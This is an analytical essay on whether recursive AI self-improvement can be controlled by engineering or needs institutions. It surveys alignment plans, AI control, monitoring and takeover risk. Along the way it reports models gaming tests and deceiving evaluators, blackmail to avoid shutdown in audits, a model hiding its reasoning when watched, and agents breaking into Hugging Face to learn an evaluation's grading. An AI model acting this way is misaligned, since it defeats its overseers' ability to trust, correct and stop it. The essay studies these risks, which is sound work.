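# Can Recursive Self-Improvement Be Controlled by Engineering Alone, and Who Should Be Responsible for It?

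## What recursive self-improvement is and what controlling it involves

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which in turn help build the next. In its full form, each system designs and trains its successor without human direction. No company is known to have such a system. At the end of 2026, AI systems do much of the development work at the leading companies, but people still choose the direction. Researchers, executives and lawmakers disagree about how to keep the process under control. Some treat control mainly as an engineering problem, while others think it depends mainly on who has the authority to set limits and the will to enforce them.

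The question became pressing this year. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude, the company's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower growth in capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to improve future models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, and he thinks models could become able to build their successors unaided "in the near future". The right length for such a wait is partly a technical matter, but in this case a chief executive decided it,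 and only for his own company.

### From Good's argument to present usage

In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good described recursive self-improvement in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which some catalogues date to 1966. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

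Better machines lead to an intelligence explosion only if their ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. Otherwise, the process slows down. Physical limits matter too. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times in June 2026, points out that new models still take more computing power to train than their predecessors, so progress depends on how fast companies build data centres.

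Good also attached a condition that people often drop when they quote him. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument therefore included control from the start, but as an assumption about the machine's character. He did not show in that passage how anyone would make the machine docile, or who "us" would be.

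Later writers gave the idea its present name. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularising the term and the notion of a "seed AI" that improves itself and so sets off the explosion. The popular picture is still of a program that rewrites itself overnight. Trishan Panch, who teaches at Harvard's school of public health, contrasts this picture with current engineering usage in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. Engineers now use the term to mean the use of AI to automate human engineers' research tasks, such as writing software, selecting training data and diagnosing errors.

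Using AI to improve AI can be ordinary engineering work. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who now works at Anthropic, had spent months cutting the time needed to train Nanochat, a small chatbot, to just over two hours. In March he gave the job to Autoresearch, an AI agent (a model that runs in a loop, uses tools and acts on the results). A week later, training took one hour and 39 minutes. The article in Hindustan Times describes the changes, such as better starting values and a wider attention window, as prosaic. Autoresearch improved a separate system and did not change itself. If people use systems built with such methods to build the next ones, the process is recursive even though no program edits itself.

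In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compares recursive self-improvement to a family line. A current AI creates a child, the child creates its own child, and each is supposedly better than the last. He then asks how anyone knows what counts as "better", since refining that definition may be part of each generation's job.

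*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also draws its main line there. Its survey of 1,250 papers found "self-improvement" used for very different things. A system might improve its outputs, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the evaluator that scores its work, or the research process itself. Chen and colleagues also ask who validates the improvement: a person who reviews every change, a person who audits results that an automatic signal has already scored, or nobody. They call improvement "bounded" when it is measured against a fixed outside standard, and "open-ended" when the system also changes that standard. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, with a person still auditing. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Chen and colleagues admit, outsiders see only what the leading companies choose to publish.

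Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement, which is a method, from "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", which are levels of ability. A company could use a good deal of recursive self-improvement without having superintelligence.

### One development cycle

When a company builds its next model, people contribute most by choosing the research questions, and two different tests of AI agents support this. In April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. But people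 had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Salvaggio describes another test in which agents got the research questions of unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they failed at choosing hypotheses and at noticing when an approach wasn't working.

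At Anthropic, an engineer sets the goal, Claude writes most of the code, and the engineer reviews it. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran this reviewer on past code changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service, which is useful but leaves most of them undetected. Meanwhile, human review has become a bottleneck, which makes it tempting to do less of it.

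Favaro and Clark say that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, while people still judge which experiments are worth running and which results to trust. To try to measure that judgment, they took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model won 64% of the time, but these moments were selected because the researcher had room to improve. On a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, models won only about 20% of the time.

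The large training run comes next. Much of the work is connecting layers of infrastructure, debugging hardware and adjusting settings until the run seems to be working properly. AI systems can do a lot of this with little supervision. According to The Economist, they can build small models on their own but still need human help with big ones. The company decides how to divide scarce computing capacity among paying customers, training and research.

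Once a model exists, alignment and safety teams evaluate it. They too use AI systems, and automation is most problematic at this stage because the checker may share the faults of the model it checks. Chen and colleagues write that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." That claim is easy to defend when the signal comes from a proof checker, but much harder when one model grades whether another is trustworthy.

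Finally, someone approves the successor. One approval lets customers use the model, and another lets the company's own researchers use it to build the next model. A company can grant either without the other. Public debate mostly concerns release to customers, but the self-improvement loop is completed by internal use, which Anthropic's 14-day wait delays.

People thus make their most important decisions at the start and end of each cycle, while AI systems do more and more of the work in between. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic want AI systems to do most of the work of developing better AI, with people eventually reduced to reading experimental results and reports.

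### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a policy writer who recently joined OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds of recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. **Weak recursion** is when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for more railways. **Strong recursion** is when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. As far as Ball knows, no technology has done this.

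Ball distinguishes weak recursion from strong by asking who specifies the tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that human researchers mostly specified the tasks, within objectives that managers had set. He sees this as ample evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. He opposes a ban on weak recursion, but he wants laws and norms to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact".

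The distinction is useful, but the boundary is less clear than the iron example suggests, because planning can pass from people to machines gradually. A manager who approves an AI-drafted research agenda based on another AI system's summary is still nominally specifying the tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment. He separates three events that people conflate: AI taking over AI research, with people functionally out of the loop; the point after which human decisions can't change the outcome; and a takeover that everyone can see. These events might or might not be years apart.

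Weak recursion can also be fast. In one of Favaro and Clark's scenarios, AI development is largely automated, but people continue to set directions and judge results. This is weak recursion by Ball's definition, but it could still strain the people who judge the results.

### Alignment, oversight and control

In AI safety, **alignment** means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail without malice, for instance when training rewards something close to the intended goal and the system learns that instead. **Human oversight** is people's ability to understand what an AI system does and to correct or stop it.

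A system can have alignment without oversight, or oversight without alignment. A well-aligned system may work in ways nobody can follow, and people can supervise a badly aligned one closely enough to prevent harm. Recursive self-improvement could make both harder to achieve. Favaro and Clark worry that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood".

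Control is broader than either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define it as the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. They write the gap between capability and control as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$ and $C_{\text{control}}$ for that combined capacity. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. The formula is shorthand, as the authors acknowledge, since nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity, and a widening gap doesn't prove that safeguards have become inadequate. It does make one thing plain: slowing capability and strengthening control are both ways to narrow the gap. But the definition puts governments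 and institutions inside "control" from the outset, so it cannot settle whether engineering alone would be enough.

People can hand a great deal of work to machines without losing control, provided they keep the right and the practical ability to take it back. The harder case is handover, in which AI systems take over decisions that people now make, up to and including the direction of AI development or of society. In *Being Against Handoverism* (thezvi), Mowshowitz doubts that the AI companies have any workable plan to avoid handover.

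### Three claims that people confuse

Arguments about engineering and control often slide between three claims.

**Control requires technical work.** Nobody can enforce a limit on something they can't measure, or vouch for a successor system they can't test. Ball says every leading company's safety strategy already relies on AI systems to monitor other AI systems and to help with security and alignment research.

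**Technical work is enough.** This claim is far more contentious. Even with a perfect test for misalignment, someone would still have to hold back a model that failed it, with customers waiting and a competitor a few weeks behind. Amodei (2026) allows for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he says that losing control of a model depends on its training, on how well people can see inside it, and on whether its developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back". The best reply is that good techniques reduce the willpower needed, because there is little reason to ship an unsafe model if the safe one costs no more and works just as well.

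The claim that **technical experts should make the decisions** is about authority. An expert may be the right person to estimate the chance that a training run goes badly wrong, but that doesn't by itself entitle the expert, or the expert's employer, to accept that risk on everyone else's behalf.

A person can consistently accept that control requires technical work and reject both of the other claims. Someone who thinks engineering can solve the whole problem might still want an elected government to decide what the resulting systems are for, while someone who thinks engineering falls short might want a body of experts to have the legal power to halt development.

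### The tasks of control

Controlling recursive self-improvement involves six tasks, which have to be assessed separately because a technique that does one may not help with another. Even a pause has several distinct requirements, as Favaro and Clark's remarks on pausing show. To be credible, it needs conditions for starting and ending it, someone to adjudicate, and a way for other developers to verify it.

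1. **Measure.** Someone has to find out how much of AI development AI systems are doing, and how much faster they make it.
2. **Set a limit.** Someone has to choose a threshold, meaning a capability or rate of progress at which a developer must add safeguards or halt.
3. **Check the successor.** Before a new system helps build the next one, someone has to test whether it is safe to use for that purpose and decide whether the evidence is good enough.
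4. **Stop.** Someone needs the technical means to slow or halt the work, the authority to use them, and a rule for when it may resume.
5. **Bind others.** Someone has to hold competitors and other countries to the same limit and verify that they comply, since whoever carries on while the rest pause could take the lead.
6. **Choose who directs.** Someone has to settle who sets the aims of the whole process, on whose behalf, and whether AI systems may ever take over that role.

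## Whether control is an engineering problem or an institutional one

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the six tasks need technical work, but they disagree about how much would remain undecided if that work succeeded. On the engineering view, not much would, and institutions can do little until the techniques exist. On the institutional view, a company or state could have every technique it wanted and still lose control, or keep control in a way that endangers everyone else.

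### The engineering view

Four premises support the claim that control is mainly an engineering problem:

1. Whether people keep control depends mostly on how the AI systems behave: whether they follow instructions, report honestly and stay within their permissions.
2. Researchers can train and test for that behaviour, and their methods improve along with the systems.
3. People don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They have to build an AI system about as good as they are at alignment research, check its work while they can still follow it, and let it do the harder part.
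4. No institution can enforce a safety property that nobody can build or test.

OpenAI once built a research programme on these premises. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it at enormous scale. This required a training method that works on tasks people can't judge unaided, and ways to check the resulting model. The team also planned to train misaligned models deliberately, to see whether its checks caught them.

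OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike said publicly that his group had struggled to get computing power. Because nobody completed the plan, the team's dissolution is weak evidence against the technical idea. It gives more support to the institutional view, since it suggests that managers can deny a technical programme the resources it needs.

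Leike kept the idea after moving to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He had been nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outcomes) were gaming software tests and deceiving people in evaluations, but the measurements improved over the following months. Anthropic's main measure is automated auditing, in which an AI agent puts the model into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and another model judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than the models from that May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Fairly simple additions to the training material cut "agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to essentially zero.

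Leike concedes that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust. He calls that problem unsolved and proposes to avoid it by aiming for a system only as good as people at alignment research. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, such a system could too. Alignment researchers can check the system because its work falls in their own field.

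This argument has a weakness, which Leike partly acknowledges. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to supervise models on "hard fuzzy tasks", where no clear right answer exists, and made little progress. Alignment research is itself such a task. Leike replies that researchers can quantify much of it and spend little time on decisions of taste. A reader's comment under the post raises a more serious difficulty. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same ones. The work also involves small judgments throughout, from how to structure the code to what to plot, so nobody can isolate them and check them separately. Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times, but that wouldn't help much if the copies share the error.

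Later evidence is also less reassuring. In January Leike judged that models' awareness of being tested had only a small effect on Anthropic's results, but he said he couldn't speak for other companies' models. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that by the autumn, outside testers had found that Astra, OpenAI's new model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Even within Anthropic, opinions differ on how encouraging the results are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document there, agrees with Leike that most current models are pretty well aligned, but it stresses how hard the remaining problem is, while he stresses that it looks solvable.

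Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, sees control as an engineering problem, but his argument does not depend on automated researchers. He has often compared AI safety with the safety of jet engines. Engineers built turbojets, found out how they failed and refined them for decades, until twin-engine planes could carry people across oceans. They did this without proving the engines safe in advance or founding a separate science of turbojet safety. LeCun expects AI to become safe the same way, through better designs.

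In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, explains why aviation was easier to make safe than AI. Aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold, while AI might go "from bicycles (GPT-2) to spaceships (AGI) in a decade". Aviation also had one outcome to track, whether the plane landed safely, while a general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence. Recursion adds another difficulty, because an AI system could help design its successor and a jet engine can't. LeCun's example of aviation also owes its success as much to institutions as to engineers, since regulators could keep an unproven engine out of passenger service and accident investigators didn't work for the manufacturer.

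The premise about enforcement is harder to refute. Suppose a legislature requires every developer to show that a successor model won't deceive its evaluators. If no test for deception works, an inspector can't tell a compliant company from a non-compliant one, however many lawyers the regulator hires. The law will then block either every model or none.

But the premise covers only rules that separate safe systems from unsafe ones. A government can ban a system without knowing how to make it safe, and an inspector who can't test a model for honesty may still be able to count the chips in a data centre. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) reason this way in *The Problem*, which sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's research scientists expect that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction,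 and they conclude that only an aggressive policy response could avert this. If they're right about the danger of present methods, institutions matter more.

### Controlling an intelligence recursion

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the most direct attack on the engineering view. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer. The paper defines an intelligence recursion as fully autonomous AI research by a population of AI systems, rather than one system that edits itself. Suppose a single AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

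They call it misguided to treat control of such a process as "a purely technical riddle" that researchers could solve once. They compare control to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission, and they call it a "wicked" problem, meaning that it is open-ended, its requirements are ambiguous, and each attempted solution can create new difficulties. A tame problem has clear boundaries and a clear test of success. Their table of examples lists finding ways to make current AI systems follow instructions as tame, and steering a population of rapidly changing AI systems, with safeguards that have to change along with it, as wicked.

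They give two reasons for pessimism. First, people have to control a recursion's first step to control the rest, and safeguards on present systems are only partly reliable. Second, nobody can run the later stages repeatedly to see what goes wrong, because a single bad run could be the disaster. They say that if people started a full-speed recursion with today's best safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

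Most of the measures they suggest for a recursion project, however, are technical. Developers could adjust the models' values, limit their hacking skills and cut them off from outside networks. They could also use lie detectors to look for deception in a model's internal processing, and have AI systems inspect each other's code for backdoors. People would review the work as a last check, although this would slow the AI systems to human speed. AI systems would also have to research better safeguards, because the old ones would go out of date.

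This is close to Leike's plan, since he too expects to update safeguards with each generation of models. The passage supports the claim that control would be endless technical work, and that someone would have to pay for it and stop the process when the safeguards fell behind. That is narrower than their claim elsewhere in the paper that managing AI risk "is not primarily a technical challenge". *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* makes a similar point by comparing a solution to alignment with a single paper that solves geopolitical stability. But jet engine safety is an engineering problem even though engineers never finish working on it.

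Mowshowitz objects in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that even the tame problems are going badly. Training AI systems to refuse harmful requests is classed as tame, yet users can still talk any system out of its safeguards unless its developer has severely reduced its everyday usefulness.

### Four arguments for the institutional view

The institutional view has better support than the word "wicked". It has four arguments, and any one of them could hold if the other three failed:

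1. Developers who compete may leave a known safety method unused because it costs them time, computing power or performance.
2. No measurement can establish how much risk is acceptable, or what makes one successor better than another. Somebody has to choose.
3. A self-improving process may run faster than companies, courts and legislatures can notice trouble and respond.
4. A process that obeys perfectly still obeys someone, and that person or government may use it against everyone else.

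#### Rivalry

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that safeguards such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and containment tests use computing power that could otherwise speed up development. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

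Astra's release is evidence on both sides. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, an expensive step that a simple model of rivalry wouldn't predict. The testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI went ahead without the evidence its testers wanted, but this isn't quite a case of a known safe method left unused, because the methods for checking Astra were breaking down.

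Rivalry can also push people out of the process without anyone deciding to exclude them. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not his employer's, Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture products better than people can. If human involvement only slows the business down, the owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel".

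The pressure could be worse between states. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. They don't expect a voluntary moratorium to hold, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. They prefer deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. They write that a treaty nobody can verify would be "toothless", which is the same premise about enforcement that the engineers start from.

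None of this makes a race inevitable. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that researchers at MIT and Columbia used game theory to analyze rival AI companies and found that they could slow down together given trust and transparency. Real companies may have less of both than the model assumes. Still, the analysis suggests that whether rivalry keeps developers from using a safe method depends on whether they can see what their rivals are doing and believe them.

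Some technical leaders accept the argument. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards alignment as the core problem of AI research. He says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that it can't do the whole job alone and that commitments to formal safety standards need outside enforcement, including international coordination. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. He thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on how much effort goes into reducing it. If he is right, a good part of this technical risk depends on political will.

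#### Acceptable risk and better successors

Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. The calculated risk was lower, and the test went ahead. Physicists could estimate the risk, but their calculations couldn't determine how much risk was acceptable. Compton's answer shows how easily a technical expert can end up making that choice for everyone else.

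A simple comparison shows where the judgment enters. Suppose a government thinks that waiting carries a probability $q$ of defeat by a rival, which it counts as a loss of size $R$. Going ahead carries a probability $p$ of losing control of the AI, which it counts as a loss of size $D$. Leaving everything else aside, going ahead looks better to that government whenever

$$p < q \cdot \frac{R}{D}$$

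If $q$ is 30%, a government that thinks losing control is as bad as defeat would accept a risk of up to 30%, while one that thinks it is 100 times as bad would accept at most 0.3%. Engineers can lower $p$, and intelligence analysts can try to estimate $q$, but neither group can discover $R/D$ by experiment. The people who bear the risk may also weigh the two losses differently from the officials who decide. The risk also accumulates across countries. If three powers each accept an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one loses control is about 27%.

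Deciding what counts as "better" is a similar choice. Zittrain asks who knows what is better when each generation helps to define it, and Leike's plan raises a more mundane version of that question. Where alignment research has no ready measure, Leike proposes that people write a scoring rubric, let automated researchers optimise against it and refine it until it is hard to cheat. Whoever writes the rubric decides which results count as better. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a citizens' assembly vote on the values AI systems should have, which developers would then train into them.

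If engineers could push the risk $p$ below every threshold that anyone seriously proposes, the choice of threshold would stop mattering, as it more or less has for most airline passengers. Current estimates are nowhere near that low. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Such figures are subjective, but as long as serious researchers hold them, the choice of threshold still matters.

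#### Slow institutions

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak describes a "mismatch in timescales" between technical progress and slower human institutions. He is answering people who expect market demand to make AI safe by default. He agrees that customers will want safe AI agents, but says that markets take time to adapt and that the technical work takes time too. With the tenfold speedup in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, a law that took two years to pass would regulate an industry that had made what used to be 20 years of progress.

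Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano, an alignment researcher, who thinks that AI companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough "to notice when things are starting to go off the rails", let alone to respond properly.

This argument doesn't clearly favour institutions. If committees are too slow, one natural response is to run safeguards at machine speed, with AI systems monitoring other AI systems, which is an engineering programme. The other is to slow the process until institutions can keep up. The choice depends on how far people can trust the automated monitors, which is the weakest part of the engineering case.

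#### Obedience to someone

Hendrycks and colleagues think that other states would be in danger even if engineers made every successor do exactly what its operator wanted. They argue that a state that lost control of its AI would threaten everyone, and that a state that built a highly capable AI and kept control of it would pose "a direct threat to the survival of its peers".

The methods that make Claude better behaved would also work in reverse, and Leike says it would be pretty easy to make an evil version that is just as smart and agentic. Barak, whose research aims at what he calls machines of faithful obedience, also worries about who gives the orders. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he wants laws to protect democracy against outcomes such as "a country of IRS agents in a datacenter". Tax officials can refuse an unlawful order, and a government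 that replaced them with perfectly obedient software would lose that check.

People can also lose control of AI without anyone acting maliciously or any AI system disobeying. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* cites work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a gradual loss of human influence driven by ordinary incentives and stress that aligning AI systems to their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, now say they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

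Even if engineers make AI obedient, safety will still depend on laws and courts to restrain the people who control it. An engineer could reply that this changes the subject, because keeping powerful people in check is an old political problem, and obedient AI at least leaves people with a problem they have faced before. That seems right as far as it goes, but an engineer who says this has accepted that engineering alone is not enough. The engineer is also assuming that the old checks would still work on a ruler who no longer needs officials and soldiers to cooperate.

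### Alignment researchers who want a limit

Barak and Christiano both work on technical alignment, and both have ended up asking for something that technique can't supply.

In March 2026 Barak thought that alignment was improving as models became more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. He was encouraged that researchers were still making progress even though human supervision alone could no longer keep models safe. They could do so by using one model to monitor another, because current models showed little sign of scheming or colluding. He warned that this might change, and that if models began to scheme, researchers would struggle to measure their alignment, let alone improve it.

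He also disagrees with people who think that AI can take over alignment research from here. He expects the work to take many rounds of experiments, with AI as an assistant, rather than one missing clever idea, and he notes that companies will keep deploying AI in more dangerous settings in the meantime. He is even more pessimistic about institutions. He writes that governments aren't rising to the challenge and that this is perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he thinks a pause isn't feasible and doubts that governments would use the time well.

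By November Barak had gone further, at least according to Mowshowitz, a sympathetic critic. Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor and restrain AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and so keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. He expects this to fail on the current path. Mowshowitz says that the plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

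The plan needs a cap because, if all AI systems improve quickly enough, misaligned ones can cross the danger level while still trailing far behind aligned ones. Better monitoring can widen the aligned systems' lead, and better defences can raise the danger level. If neither keeps pace, someone has to slow frontier development, and no monitoring technique gives anyone the authority to make a competitor slow down.

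Christiano is harder to dismiss as an outsider to engineering, because he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In his Hinton Lectures in November, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He would put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He admits that the figure does not come from a quantitative model.

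Christiano starts with training, where developers reward models for high scores and models learn to pursue them, sometimes by cheating and lying. Penalising the cheating may teach a model to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes "promising but partial". He points to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. He thinks the agents acted almost as they would in an attempted takeover, except that they didn't treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

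Christiano wants to slow down now so that people will be able to stop later. He argues that if a company built a very powerful system today and held it back for safety, the system or the methods might well be stolen, because security at the leading companies is too weak. Some of the time gained by slowing down would therefore go into engineering work on security, alignment and risk assessment. He treats a slowdown as a condition for technical success, so his view doesn't fit neatly into either camp. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a similar position. It supports serious work on restraint but rejects some advocates' advice that safety researchers should more or less give up on technical progress, because work on making automated alignment researchers safe still seems worthwhile even if alignment is difficult.

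### Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to both

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject an assumption that most people on both sides share, that AI development is heading for a superintelligence which would escape ordinary means of control. They argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly, and that greater intelligence does not by itself bring uncontrollable power. They recommend familiar safeguards, such as monitoring, fail-safes and narrow permissions, as well as resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting AI to a few approved developers, partly because doing so concentrates power.

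On this view, the engineering camp is wrong to focus on making the model safe, since the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The institutional camp is also wrong if it thinks that only emergency powers would be enough.

The summer's incidents were a serious test for Kapoor and Narayanan. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. If the break-in at Hugging Face was a security failure, it calls for tighter permissions and better isolation, which people already know how to build, but if it was an alignment failure, a more capable model may find a way through those too.

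Their approach depends most on speed, because resilience takes years to build. Hospitals have to replace old software, and governments have to train inspectors. If AI research becomes ten times faster, these defences could arrive late, even though each is ordinary. Barak's complaint that governments are barely preparing counts against resilience as much as against a pause, because both require governments to act.

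### Which premises evidence could test

Most of these premises are empirical, and people could do much more to test them than they have so far.

| Premise | Empirical? | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods keep working as AI systems outgrow their checkers | Yes | Whether audits find faults that researchers have planted on purpose, and whether audit scores predict behaviour in real use |
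| An automated researcher can take over the harder part of alignment | Yes | Whether independent people and unrelated models confirm its results on tasks without clear answers |
| Institutions can't enforce a property that nobody can test | Partly | Whether inspectors can enforce a rule about chips or training runs when they can't judge the model itself |
| Rivalry keeps known safety methods unused | Yes | Which companies adopt a method of known cost, and whether they drop it after a rival's release |
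| Acceptable risk and "better" are not technical facts | No | None directly; estimates below every proposed threshold would make the choice of threshold matter less |
| Institutions react more slowly than the process runs | Yes | Time from a first warning to a binding response, compared with the time between model generations |
| Perfect obedience leaves open whom the system obeys | No | None directly; audits could establish who can give orders and who can countermand them |
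| Ordinary safeguards and resilience are enough | Yes | Whether permissions and isolation still hold against more capable models, and how quickly society repairs the damage when they fail |

The rivalry premise should be among the easiest to test, because companies make the relevant choice every few months. But outsiders lack a record of which safeguards a company considered, how much time and money each would have taken, and why managers turned some of them down. OpenAI did slow down when it paused over Astra, but that one case can't show how the company would behave with a rival's release a week away.

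The premise about alignment methods is harder to test, because the best evidence would come from systems that people can't yet build safely. Researchers can approximate that evidence with experiments like Anthropic's in April, in which a weak model supervised a stronger one on problems with known answers. Repeated failures in such experiments would greatly weaken the engineering view. Success would be weaker evidence in its favour, since a model that recognises the experiment might behave well only until it ends.

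## Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development

Anyone who wants to cap the pace of AI development, or just keep safeguards up to date with it, has to know how fast it is and how much of that speed comes from AI. The most thorough public attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

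### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to their list, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, headcount, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and past gains in algorithmic efficiency. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

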